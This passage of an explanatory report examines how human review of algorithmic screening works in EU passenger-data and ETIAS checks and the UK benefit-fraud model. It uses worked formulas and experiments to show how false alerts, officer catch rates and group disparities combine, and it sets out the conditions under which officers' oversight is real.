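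The police or customs officers who receive a confirmed match must also consider the human review. Under paragraph 208, if its result differs from the automated one, they are to prefer the human result "where applicable". This adds little protection in practice when the reviewer has rejected the match, since the unit shouldn't have sent it to them. It matters more when the reviewer confirms only part of what the computer suggested.

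Paragraph 207 requires the unit to document its processing, including the human review, so that others can check whether it was lawful. The unit's data protection officer must have access to the criteria and databases, and the national supervisory authority may inspect them. An auditor could compare the unit's records with what happened to the passengers afterwards to find an officer who is too quick to confirm matches from one country.

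Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court. The authorities needn't show them the criteria at that stage, since smugglers could use the criteria to avoid detection. If a passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria, under paragraph 211. The passenger must have the same opportunity unless state security is at stake.

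A passenger can't use any of these rights without knowing that a match occurred. Thönnes and Vavoula think the judgment implies a duty to inform people about confirmed matches, but when they wrote in 2023, neither the directive nor most of the national laws contained one.

### Can officers do what the Court expects?

Thönnes and Vavoula welcome the judgment but doubt that its safeguards will be enough. They object that the Court treated false matches as a problem without saying how many would be too many. If five wrong matches in six are acceptable, a government might ask why 50 in 51 are not. Terrorists are so rare among passengers that most alerts are false. This came up at the hearing, but the Court never discusses it in the judgment. They question whether procedural rules can make up for this flaw.

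The German figures suggest that the flaw affects the two comparisons differently. The authorities found more than 12,000 wanted people in a year, so such people are not especially rare among air passengers. Better identity data could also remove many of the false database matches, which often come from similar names. The base-rate argument is much stronger against the criteria, which are meant to find offenders the police do not already know about.

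They also criticize the Court for telling member states to write clear and precise rules for the reviewing officer while saying little about what those rules should contain. They doubt that officers can engage meaningfully with the results while facing thousands of false matches.

German officers discarded about 147,000 cases in 2025. Their unit has 100 staff posts. If everyone in it worked 1,600 hours a year and did nothing but review matches, they could spend about 39 minutes on each case. The real figure must be lower, because the unit also received 7,120 requests to search stored data and some of its staff presumably do other work. Even a third of that time would be enough to compare a name, a date of birth and a passport number. So workload alone doesn't make it impossible to review database matches, at least in Germany.

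For the 4,615 pattern cases, the lack of guidance is a bigger problem than the lack of time. Even with a whole hour, an officer still needs to know what would turn an unusual route into a reasonable suspicion, and the court left that to each member state. According to Kuşkonmaz, member states are reluctant to share their risk assessments with each other, so officers in different countries may well apply different standards to the same passenger.

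Thönnes and Vavoula also worry about selective adherence. The police who receive a match are supposed to check it again, but they may come from the same region as the reviewer and share the same prejudices. The evidence for selective adherence is mixed, but a second check by people with the same beliefs is a weak safeguard either way.

### What the judgment could mean for ETIAS

The EU plans to use similar screening for ETIAS, its travel authorisation for visa-free visitors. Besides checking databases, the system will compare each application with "screening rules", which the ETIAS regulation defines as "an algorithm enabling profiling". These rules screen for signs of a security risk, illegal immigration or a high epidemic risk. The ETIAS Central Unit, based at the EU border agency Frontex, sets the risk indicators.

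If an application produces a match, the Central Unit verifies it and sends it to a national unit in the responsible country. The national unit must then "assess" the risk and decide whether to authorise the journey. In Part II of their Verfassungsblog article, Thönnes and Vavoula argue that this wording is far from the clear and precise rules that the Court demanded for air passengers. They add that leaving the details to member states is harder to defend for ETIAS because it rests on a regulation, which applies directly, while a directive gives national legislatures room to fill in the details.

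Frontex knows why the screening rules select certain applicants, but the national officer responsible for deciding their cases may not know how the rules work. A handbook and a screening board are supposed to help, but the regulation gives little detail on what the handbook must contain, and the board includes no independent supervisor.

Suppose the rules flag a 26-year-old applicant because many people of her age from her region have overstayed. The national officer could ask for proof of her job and her return ticket, but couldn't judge how much weight to give the match without knowing how often such matches had been right. If the officer refused her, the standard form would have a space for an explanation, but no rule sets how much the officer must write there. Thönnes and Vavoula doubt that applicants refused this way would learn enough to challenge the decision.

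They suggest giving the Central Unit a larger role in the review, with clear criteria and guidance on automation bias and selective adherence. This would make decisions more uniform and put the review closer to the people who understand the rules. But it would give more power to Frontex, whose human rights record they criticise, so they would combine it with stronger supervision by the EDPS.

The judgment doesn't automatically apply to ETIAS, because the Court was interpreting the PNR Directive. A government could argue that ETIAS mainly controls immigration and that refusing a travel authorisation is less serious than suspecting someone of terrorism. But security is one of ETIAS's stated purposes, and the Court based its requirements partly on fundamental rights that bind the EU in both fields.

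Nobody can yet observe how the national units handle matches, because ETIAS hasn't started. In July 2026, *Travelers Get a Reprieve as Europe Pushes Back Its ETIAS Entry Requirement* (Price, 2026) reported a delay until 2027. A month later the EU postponed the launch indefinitely, according to *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (Euronews, 2026). Technical trouble with the Entry/Exit System, the EU's new register of border crossings by non-EU visitors, caused the postponement (Corry, 2026, *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*). In mid-October there was still no confirmed date (Corry, 2026, *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*).

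The EU gave its large border databases extra time to comply with the AI Act's rules on human oversight. If the delay pushes the start of ETIAS past August 2027, any AI in its screening could lose that extra time.

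## If human review is weak, how accurate and even-handed must the model be?

The Court of Justice accepted a system that is wrong about most of the people it flags, provided that officers check every match. Careful review can therefore make up for some inaccuracy in the model. The smaller the share of false alerts that officers dismiss, the more accurate the model must be. An agency that knows this share can work out how accurate its model needs to be.

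### How much accuracy makes up for weak review?

A wrongful referral happens when officers pass on an innocent person for a search or an investigation. The number of wrongful referrals in a year is:

*W* = *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f* × (1 − *c*)

Here *N* is the number of people screened, *p* the base rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *c* the share of false alerts that officers dismiss. So *N* × (1 − *p*) is the number of innocent people, and 1 − *c* is the share of false alerts that officers do not dismiss.

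In the earlier border example, 10 million people travelled, 100 of them were couriers, and a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent led to about 50,000 false alerts. If officers dismiss 85 percent of these, they wrongly refer about 7,500 people. If they dismiss only 40 percent, they wrongly refer 30,000.

Now suppose the agency decides that 7,500 wrongful referrals a year is the most it can accept. Rearranging the formula gives the highest false-positive rate it can tolerate:

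*f* = *W* / [*N* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*)]

| Share of false alerts that officers dismiss | Highest tolerable false-positive rate | False alerts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.5% | 150,000 |
| 85% | 0.5% | 50,000 |
| 53% | 0.16% | 16,000 |
| 40% | 0.125% | 12,500 |
| 0% (no review) | 0.075% | 7,500 |

London's face-recognition officers, whose job was rather different, dismissed at most 53 percent of false alerts. If an agency's officers dismissed false alerts at that rate, its model's false-positive rate would need to be about a third of what the agency could accept if they dismissed 85 percent.

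Overestimating the share of false alerts that officers dismiss does the most damage when the agency thinks that share is very high. If the agency assumes that officers dismiss 95 percent of false alerts and the real figure is 90 percent, it will have twice as many wrongful referrals as it planned for. If it assumes 40 percent and the real figure is 35 percent, it will have only 8 percent more than planned.

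Somebody still has to choose the limit. That limit should depend on what happens to the people referred. An agency might accept thousands of unnecessary luggage searches but very few unnecessary arrests. Thönnes and Vavoula, writing in Verfassungsblog, interpret the Court of Justice as saying that a higher false-positive rate makes the interference with people's rights more serious.

Very low false-positive rates are also hard to confirm. In a test on 10,000 innocent travellers, a model with a rate of 0.075 percent would produce 7.5 false alerts on average, and one with a rate of 0.125 percent would produce 12.5. Chance could easily hide that difference. With a million travellers, the expected numbers are 750 and 1,250, and chance would not hide the difference, but the agency would have to know that all million were innocent.

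### What does a higher threshold cost?

Raising the threshold is the quickest way to lower the false-positive rate, but the model then misses more couriers. Officers miss some too, because they dismiss some genuine alerts along with the false ones. If the model flags a share *s* of the couriers and officers dismiss a share *d* of those genuine alerts, officers refer *N* × *p* × *s* × (1 − *d*) couriers.

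The next table compares three ways to stay within the limit of 7,500 wrongful referrals. The figures for couriers are invented, but they follow the earlier example, in which a higher threshold cut the number flagged from 90 to 60.

| | False-positive rate | Couriers flagged | Couriers referred after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review (officers dismiss 85% of false alerts and 10% of genuine ones) | 0.5% | 90 | 81 |
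| Weak review (officers dismiss 40% of false alerts and 5% of genuine ones) | 0.125% | 64 | 61 |
| No review | 0.075% | 55 | 55 |

Innocent travellers are equally well protected in all three cases, but to achieve this the agency lets 20 more couriers through with weak review and 26 more with none.

Careful review is worthwhile here only because the officers can tell false alerts from genuine ones. If they dismissed 39 percent of the genuine alerts, they would refer 55 couriers, and the agency could get the same result by raising the threshold and dropping the review. If they dismissed 85 percent of all alerts at random, they would also stay within the limit, but they would refer only 13 or 14 couriers.

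A higher threshold can also improve the review by giving officers more time. With a false-positive rate of 0.125 percent, the ten officers from the earlier example would have 76 minutes for each alert instead of 19. If they were missing false alerts because they were rushed, they may now catch more than 40 percent of them, and the agency could lower the threshold again. The extra time won't help much if the files don't contain enough information to show that an alert is false.

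The agency can avoid this trade-off by improving the model. For example, identity data that separates people who share a name can reduce false alerts without letting more couriers through.

### The calculation for two groups

A limit on the total says nothing about who bears the mistakes. For two groups, A and B, an innocent member of A is more likely than an innocent member of B to be wrongly referred by this factor:

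ratio = (*f*A / *f*B) × (1 − *c*A) / (1 − *c*B)

Suppose groups A and B each have 100,000 innocent members, and the model flags 1 percent of those in A and 0.5 percent of those in B. The model then produces 1,000 false alerts about A and 500 about B.

| False alerts dismissed, group A | False alerts dismissed, group B | Wrongful referrals, A | Wrongful referrals, B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
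| 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 500 | 2 |
| 80% | 80% | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| 70% | 85% | 300 | 75 | 4 |
| 90% | 80% | 100 | 100 | 1 |

Officers who are equally careful with both groups spare 800 people in A and 400 in B, but an innocent person in A is still twice as likely to be searched. An agency therefore can't answer a complaint about a skewed model by pointing out that its officers treat everyone alike.

To remove the gap, officers would have to dismiss a larger share of the false alerts about group A. This could happen unintentionally if those alerts more often have an innocent explanation that is easy to find, such as a community's habit of paying for tickets in cash. Officers could also do it deliberately, by being more sceptical of alerts about group A. But they would need to know how skewed the model was, and they might break the law by treating people differently because of their group.

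The formula also shows how even-handed the model must be. If the agency accepts a final ratio of at most 1.25 and review is ineffective, the model's own ratio can't exceed 1.25. If officers dismiss 70 percent of the false alerts about A and 85 percent of those about B, the model's ratio can't exceed 0.625. It would have to flag innocent people in group A less often than those in group B to compensate for the officers. Few agencies could defend a model designed that way, so most would have to deal with the officers' behaviour instead.

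### Why the catch rate changes with the model

So far, the calculation has treated the officers' catch rate as fixed. In practice it can fall when the model improves, for two reasons.

First, some false alerts are much easier to recognise than others. Suppose that 40,000 of the 50,000 false alerts at the border are easy, such as a passenger who shares a name with a suspect but is thirty years younger. Officers dismiss 95 percent of these. The other 10,000 concern people whose travel looks suspicious, and officers dismiss 45 percent of them, which brings the overall rate to 85 percent.

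Developers then improve the name matching, which removes 37,500 of the easy false alerts and cuts the false-positive rate by three quarters, to 0.125 percent. If officers still dismissed 85 percent of false alerts, they would wrongly refer 1,875 people. But most of the remaining alerts are hard, so officers who are as skilled as before now dismiss only 55 percent and wrongly refer 5,625 people.

The second reason is that people check a system less closely when it is usually right. Researchers in human factors, the branch of psychology that studies how people work with machines, call this the control problem and have found it in aviation, shipping, driving and industrial control. Operators notice more of a system's failures when it is visibly unreliable than when it is good. Experts are as prone to the control problem as beginners, and training does little to prevent it.

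A small improvement in a model can make the final decisions worse if reviewers become less attentive. Suppose a welfare model is wrong in 10 percent of cases and reviewers correct 60 percent of its mistakes, leaving 4 percent of decisions wrong. A better model is wrong in 5 percent of cases, but reviewers have come to trust it and correct only 10 percent of its mistakes, leaving 4.5 percent of decisions wrong. If a third model is wrong in only 0.5 percent of cases, the reviewers' attention no longer matters much. These figures are invented, and attention won't always drop enough to cancel out the improvement.

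In screening for rare offences, nearly all alerts are false, but the model is nearly always right when it does not flag someone. The control problem therefore mostly concerns the people it does not flag.

### When can a model act without real review?

A growing number of human-factors researchers have concluded, somewhat reluctantly, that agencies shouldn't use a model for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than people at the task. If it is that good, they think it matters little if officers merely approve its recommendations. If it isn't, an agency can divide the job, giving software only the parts it does extremely well and leaving people real work on the rest. The agency can also use a plainly imperfect tool as a second opinion, because people stay alert when they know a tool is often wrong.

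The argument is sound for a model that hardly ever makes mistakes, but being better than people is a much lower standard. In one comparison, software predicted US Supreme Court rulings correctly 75 percent of the time, while 83 legal experts were right 60 percent of the time. The software was still wrong in one case out of four. If a welfare office used a model with that error rate, the people it wronged would take little comfort from the fact that officers had made more mistakes. The comparison also has to cover each group separately, because a model can make fewer mistakes than officers overall but more about disabled claimants.

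In 2018, New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which pays for treatment after injuries, planned to introduce a system that could approve simple claims but could not reject any. Staff would decide the rest. The corporation receives about 2 million claims a year and accepts around 96 percent of them, and it built the system with data from 12 million earlier claims. Because the system couldn't reject claims, it didn't need a human check to protect claimants from wrongful refusals. A wrong approval would cost the corporation money but wouldn't harm the claimant. Claimants could still be treated unequally if one group's claims went to staff more often, since those claims take longer to decide.

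A border agency can't copy this completely. It can let software clear travellers, as most already do, but every alert leads towards something unwelcome.

EDPS recommends a different precaution, a "presumption of automation by default", where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation should then treat the system as if it operated on its own and apply effective oversight to it. This doesn't turn the recommendations into automated decisions in law or remove the need for officers. One way to apply the presumption is to assume, when deciding whether a model is good enough to use, that officers will catch none of its errors. The border agency would then need a false-positive rate of 0.075 percent, and any errors its officers caught would provide an extra margin of safety.

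If the officers really do dismiss 85 percent of false alerts, this precaution makes the agency miss many couriers it could have flagged. In the example above, the model flagged only 55 couriers with the stricter threshold, instead of 90. Still, it seems reasonable to assume that the officers dismiss no false alerts until the agency has measured how many they dismiss, and then to use a cautious estimate from the measurements.

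EDPS also warns that human oversight can become an excuse for using a bad system, because an organisation that expects people to catch the errors may test less thoroughly. It gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments, especially for rare cancers and unusual patients. Its providers had relied on oncologists to notice, but many of these doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it.

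### The UK's benefit-fraud model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people with low incomes. An advance is a loan to new claimants who need money before their first regular payment. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the model scores almost a million requests a year. It sends those it scores as high-risk to staff, who decide what to do.

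An internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities in referrals and outcomes for every protected characteristic it examined, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported the findings after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request.

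These findings are a good reason to investigate, but they don't show how unfair the model is. With half a million people in each of two groups, even a difference between flagging 2.0 and 2.1 percent would be statistically significant. And if fraud were more common in one group, an even-handed model would refer more people from that group. The calculation above depends on the share of *honest* claimants in each group whom the model flags.

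The department may have a way to estimate this. According to DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff receive high-risk requests mixed with requests from a control group, which is meant to reduce human bias. If the control group is a random sample, it shows what staff find when the model hasn't chosen the case. Suppose it contains 1,900 honest claimants from each of two groups, and the model would have flagged 95 from the first and 38 from the second. The false-positive rates are then 5 and 2 percent, a ratio of 2.5. Staff would have to be much better at clearing honest people in the first group to offset this difference.

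Review can't prevent all of the harm, though. Someone who asks for an advance may need it for food or rent, and a referral can delay the payment even if staff clear the request. If *a* is the harm done by the delay and *b* the further harm done by a wrongful refusal, the total harm to honest claimants is:

*N* × (1 − *p*) × *f* × [*a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*]

Perfect reviewers would eliminate the second part of the harm but not the first, which comes from delays. Only a lower false-positive rate or a faster review reduces that. The EDPS similarly points out that when a system picks people out for arrest and search, officers might not release them until the damage is done. If a Canadian targeting officer rules out a passenger before the plane lands, the review causes no such delay.

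DWP takes this into account. Its *Fairness assessment including statistical analysis* covers April 2024 to March 2025 and considers disparities alongside the model's performance, the risk of fraud and the safeguards in place. DWP says it also weighs effects on claimants, including the timeliness of payments. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for Parliament, had earlier concluded that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". The department then promised to publish its analysis of bias.

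*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the IMA, which monitors citizens' rights, examined possible discrimination by the model on grounds of nationality and sought assurances from the department. The IMA closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action.

In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year, what proportion were upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. The department replied that it doesn't use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). It gave no rates. The reply can be accurate if claims flagged by a model always pass through a member of staff before an investigation, but its accuracy then depends largely on the word "directly".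 The Home Office defended its visa tool in a similar way, and it also left open how much difference the member of staff makes.

The department is now extending the approach. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, and that staff would make all the decisions. Under the EDPS presumption, staff review wouldn't count in the new model's favour until the department could show how many honest claimants its staff clear, and in which groups.

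### Could a very accurate model replace the officer?

If review is often weak, an agency might do better to spend its money on the model. The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) makes the fullest case for this in *A Right to a Human Decision*. He finds no general justification for a right to have a human decide one's case. Where a machine and a person can both do a task, he argues, the machine will often produce fewer false positives and fewer false negatives. American constitutional law requires a process that keeps the overall risk of error acceptably low, not a correct decision in every case, and a good model may meet that standard better than an official.

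Huq cites Flint, Michigan, which had used a highly effective model to find defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to pressure from residents and let people choose where to dig, and they found far fewer bad pipes. He suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, from a model that doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets the industry's usual standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his position as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

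Flint shows the harm that distrusting a good model can do. But digging up a pipe shows whether the model was right. Decisions about people are harder to replace with an accurate prediction, partly because its accuracy is harder to know and because people, unlike pipes, can offer explanations.

The accuracy figure depends on the labels in the data, which record what officials decided. The British model learns from the outcomes of past requests for advances. Suppose staff refused some requests because the claimant missed a phone call, and these refusals were labelled as fraud. Out of 1,000 alerts, 400 might be counted as correct even though 60 of those people were honest. If disabled claimants missed more calls, the model would learn to flag them, and the test would count many of those false alerts as correct. A higher accuracy score on this data could therefore partly reflect better prediction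 of missed calls.

A model's accuracy can also change after the test. EDPS notes that designers always make assumptions about the conditions a system will work in, and that these assumptions can prove wrong. For example, a new benefit rule can make an ordinary claim look odd. The DWP states in its record that it retrains its model if performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities.

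When an agency screens for rare offences, it can notice some of these changes without knowing who is innocent. Nearly all alerts are false, so if alerts double while the number of travellers stays the same, the false-positive rate has probably doubled too. With no review, wrongful referrals would then rise from 7,500 to 15,000. But false alerts could also shift from one group to another without changing the total, and the agency would miss this unless it counted alerts for each group separately.

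Requiring a model to be even-handed is also imprecise, because reasonable measures of fairness conflict. Suppose 200 of 1,000 requests from group A are fraudulent, and 100 of 1,000 from group B. A model flags 80 percent of the fraudulent requests and 10 percent of the honest ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 160 | 80 |
| False alerts | 80 | 90 |
| Share of honest people flagged | 10% | 10% |
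| Share of alerts that are false | 33% | 53% |

Honest people in the two groups face the same risk of an alert. But an alert about someone in group B is more likely to be false, and members of group B could object to that. The agency could raise the threshold for group B until the model flagged 70 fraudulent and 35 honest requests. A third of the alerts in each group would then be false, but the model would flag 3.9 percent of honest people in group B, compared with 10 percent in group A.

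Huq notes that mathematicians have proved an agency generally can't equalise all such measures at once. He adds that returning to human decisions doesn't solve this, because people can distribute their mistakes just as unevenly and make more of them. He is right, but somebody still has to decide which kind of unfairness is worse, and a higher accuracy score doesn't settle that.

The conflict between fairness and accuracy is less strict. In *Disciplining Deliberation*, the philosopher Sina Fazelpour (2024) explains that people expect one because the best model that satisfies a fairness rule can't be more accurate than the best of all possible models. But it may be just as accurate. Many models often perform almost equally well overall while treating groups quite differently, so an agency should look for a fairer one before it assumes that fairness requires giving up accuracy. Fazelpour also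 argues that a model's fairness and accuracy don't carry over directly to the decisions that people make with it.

### Why an average doesn't settle one person's case

Even a model that is very accurate overall can be wrong about an individual claimant. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman. The authorities refused her housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake, and the mistake was discovered only when one conscientious official looked into it. A lower error rate would have meant fewer cases like hers, but it wouldn't have helped Taylor herself.

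In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide individual justice, which he defines as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. A model works by generalising from earlier cases, so more data will improve its generalisations but won't turn them into individual assessments.

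Huq doubts that people are entitled to this kind of treatment. Governments require everyone to wear seatbelts because of what happens to people in general, and this wrongs nobody. He sees no obvious reason why predictions about bail or parole should be different. He also points out that a model can use detailed facts about a person, while an official may rely on a crude generalisation.

His argument is weaker when the question is what someone has already done, and he partly accepts this. He borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, can guess that it is blue now and will probably be right. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has a different kind of evidence, because she would have noticed if the screen were another colour, whereas the owner would still have guessed blue.

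Suppose 97 of 100 requests with a certain pattern turn out to be fraudulent. If the model flags a claimant because her request has that pattern, it would have flagged her whether or not she had lied. The pattern may justify looking at her request first, but it is a poor reason to conclude that she committed fraud. Her bank statements would be a much better one.

Huq replies that the main problem with penalties based on statistics is that they don't deter people, which is the state's problem and not the individual's. But the claimant has an interest too, because being honest protects her only if the penalty depends on what she did, and not on a pattern she shares with people who lied.

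A model can therefore be accurate enough to choose which cases officers look at without replacing evidence about the person. Huq's position is stronger for pure predictions, such as whether someone will reoffend, because the officer has no equivalent of a bank statement to check. Even there, he doesn't think machines should make decisions with an ethical component, such as how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail.

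In *The Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Jeremias Adam-Prassl (2026) judges the existing law more harshly than Binns does. He concludes that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has neither ensured accurate decisions nor protected people's dignity, and he wants the law to support human agency in other ways. He is criticizing how the right has worked, so one can accept his criticism and still think a proper hearing would be valuable if people got one.

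Binns sees two difficulties with adding human judgement to such systems. Individual justice can conflict with consistency, since two officers may judge the same circumstances differently. It can also be distributed unevenly if some people get an officer's full attention and others get only the model's output. Officers who listen patiently to claimants from group B and hurry through those from group A could turn a model's twofold gap into a fourfold one, as in the calculation for two groups.

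## What must officers have for their review to be real?

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for a person to oversee a system effectively: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the job. The paper derives these from what averting a risk requires. Some action must be available, and the person must know about it, be able to carry it out and want to do so.

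These four conditions describe the reviewer's situation, which determines whether oversight is meaningful in the sense used here. An officer could meet them all and still miss many of a model's mistakes, so an agency also has to measure results.

The first three conditions are also roughly what philosophers require before they hold someone morally responsible. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. An officer whose decisions change nothing may well feel the same way about a wrongful search.

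### Power to change the outcome

An officer has this power if pressing "dismiss" lets the traveller through without a search. Sterz and colleagues contrast real power with "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. At a border, dismissing an alert would be a pseudo-option if staff in the arrivals hall still saw the red flag and searched the traveller anyway. The power can also come too late, for example if the officer opens the file after the plane has landed.

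Officers must be able to overrule the model without being punished for it. If an officer dismisses an alert and the traveller turns out to be a courier, managers can easily find out who made the decision, but probably nobody will ask who confirmed a false alert. The EDPS recommends that organisations investigate why a mistake was possible before they blame the person who made it. If an officer missed something on a day with 300 alerts, investigators should ask why there were so many.

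An agency can test this condition by following 100 alerts that officers dismissed and counting how often colleagues searched the traveller anyway. It can also compare the performance appraisals of officers who often override the model with those of equally accurate officers who rarely do.

### Knowledge that doesn't come from the score

An officer needs to know enough about the traveller, the model and the available actions to recognise and correct a mistake. The best evidence of this knowledge is that the officer can do the task without the model. In the Basque Country, police and judges use a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, many reportedly lacked the training to interpret the scores, and some followed them uncritically.

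The officer also needs evidence that the model didn't use. If the file contains only the model's inputs, the officer can reweigh them but can't learn anything new, such as that the traveller is going to a funeral.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between a relevant fact being unavailable, the reviewer not noticing it, and the reviewer misinterpreting it. Suppose a traveller's hotel booking would clear her. The booking may be missing from the file, the officer may overlook it because it is on the ninth screen, or the officer may see it but not realise that the hotel hosts a trade fair that week. Access to another database solves only the first problem. A better screen layout would help with the second, and training or experience with the third.

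An agency can test whether officers can tell false alerts from correct ones by giving them old files with known answers and hiding the model's score. If an officer can't tell them apart even then, more authority won't help.

### Self-control and enough time

Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean that a person can choose any of the available actions and follow through. Exhaustion or boredom can take this away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles in a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Replacing that person wouldn't fix the problem, because the fault lies in the job.

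Officers also need enough time for each case. EDPS points out that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. Similarly, an officer can compare two passport numbers in a minute but may need half an hour to decide whether an unusual route is suspicious. EDPS also describes content moderators who have only seconds to judge violent images, often without mental health support.

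Interest in the work matters too. In Faas and colleagues' grading workshops, some people preferred to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. If officers could choose their files, the dull ones might get the least attention. Faas and colleagues recommend making the work stimulating, keeping its demands tolerable, and giving people some control, contact with colleagues, and chances to use and develop their skills. They didn't test whether people in such jobs catch more mistakes.

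An agency can look for fatigue by comparing catch rates in the first and last hours of a shift. It can also compare the time officers spend on each file with the time a competent officer needs.

### Intentions that fit the job

The fourth condition fails most obviously when a reviewer wants to do harm. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. More often, the condition fails because the employer rewards the wrong thing.

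Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax records and sent out debt notices when the two differed. Employees formally had to validate the notices, but EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review because managers set targets for the number of notices rather than their accuracy. A target like this would have the same effect on someone reviewing a model's alerts, though Robodebt itself matched data and didn't use a learned model.

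A quota for overrides would be a mistake as well. Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs may override a system just to feel needed. They also warn about conflicting roles, as when a manager has to make hiring fairer but also invite only the candidates who look best on paper. A border agency could reduce this conflict by having someone who isn't responsible for seizure figures appraise the reviewing officers.

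Intentions are the hardest condition to measure, and the EU's hiring and lending experiment suggests that asking officers about them won't reveal much. The agency can instead check whether agreeing with the model improves an officer's pay, appraisal or daily total, and whether officers confirm more alerts in the week before a target is due.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, based on a year of freedom of information requests, reports that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

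Suppose an official handles 40 recommendations about migrants a day and needs five minutes to explain each rejection. Rejecting ten adds 50 minutes of writing, while accepting all 40 adds none. An official who is behind schedule therefore has a reason to accept recommendations regardless of the facts of the migrants' cases.

The ICO quotes the Home Office as saying that staff consider every recommendation and that "there are no targets on levels of accept and rejects". The Home Office also says IPIC isn't trained, so it is not a model in the sense used here. Having no target is a safeguard, but rejecting a recommendation still takes extra work. According to Privacy International, lawyers for people in immigration detention have said that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. Nobody has published figures showing how much the rule changes officials' decisions.

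Sterz and colleagues predict this kind of problem. Having to justify a decision can make people more careful, but someone who has to file a report after each override may avoid overriding when the reason is hard to put into words. Dropping written reasons would make it harder for auditors to compare decisions. A better rule would require the same short note whether the officer confirms or overrides an alert, naming one fact other than the score that decided the case. An officer who can't name such a fact when confirming an alert probably hasn't checked it.

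### Which remedies have worked?

Training is the most common proposal, and it seems to help most when it shows people how the system fails. The EDPS cites research on industrial process control in which experiencing failures during training reduced automation bias, but Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence on training as inconsistent. A course that shows officers 50 of the model's real mistakes should therefore help more than a general introduction to AI, but it won't stop them from becoming less vigilant when the model is usually right.

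Showing the model's confidence has also produced mixed results. It helped in the beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues. In an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, yet put in less effort when the AI was confident. Putting in less effort saves time if the confidence is justified, but it is risky when conditions change and the model is confidently wrong.

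Some designs try to make people think before they accept an answer, for example with a checklist, a waiting period or a request to rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs with two simple kinds of explanation in a nutrition task with 199 online participants. When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs correctly identified the source of carbohydrate 27 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for those who saw simple explanations. This is a large relative improvement, but people using the forcing designs still got nearly three quarters of these cases wrong.

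The benefit went mainly to participants who enjoy effortful thinking. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants also disliked the designs. One researcher it quotes expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate such friction, but says that people making routine decisions usually abandon demanding systems. Reviewing alerts is both high-stakes and routine, so officers might tolerate the designs or abandon them.

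**Judging before seeing the score** should keep the score from influencing how an officer reads the file. But in the heart-sound experiment with 48 physicians, those who answered first did no better in the end. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a task that border officers do. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that judged 92.5 percent of the pairs correctly.

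In one experiment, 86 people each judged 120 pairs of faces. They judged a third of the pairs alone and a third with the AI's answer beside the faces. For the remaining third, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs, in which case they could change their own.

| | AI's answer shown from the start | Own answer first, AI shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
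| Final answers that were right | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| AI's mistakes that participants caught | 72% | 62% |

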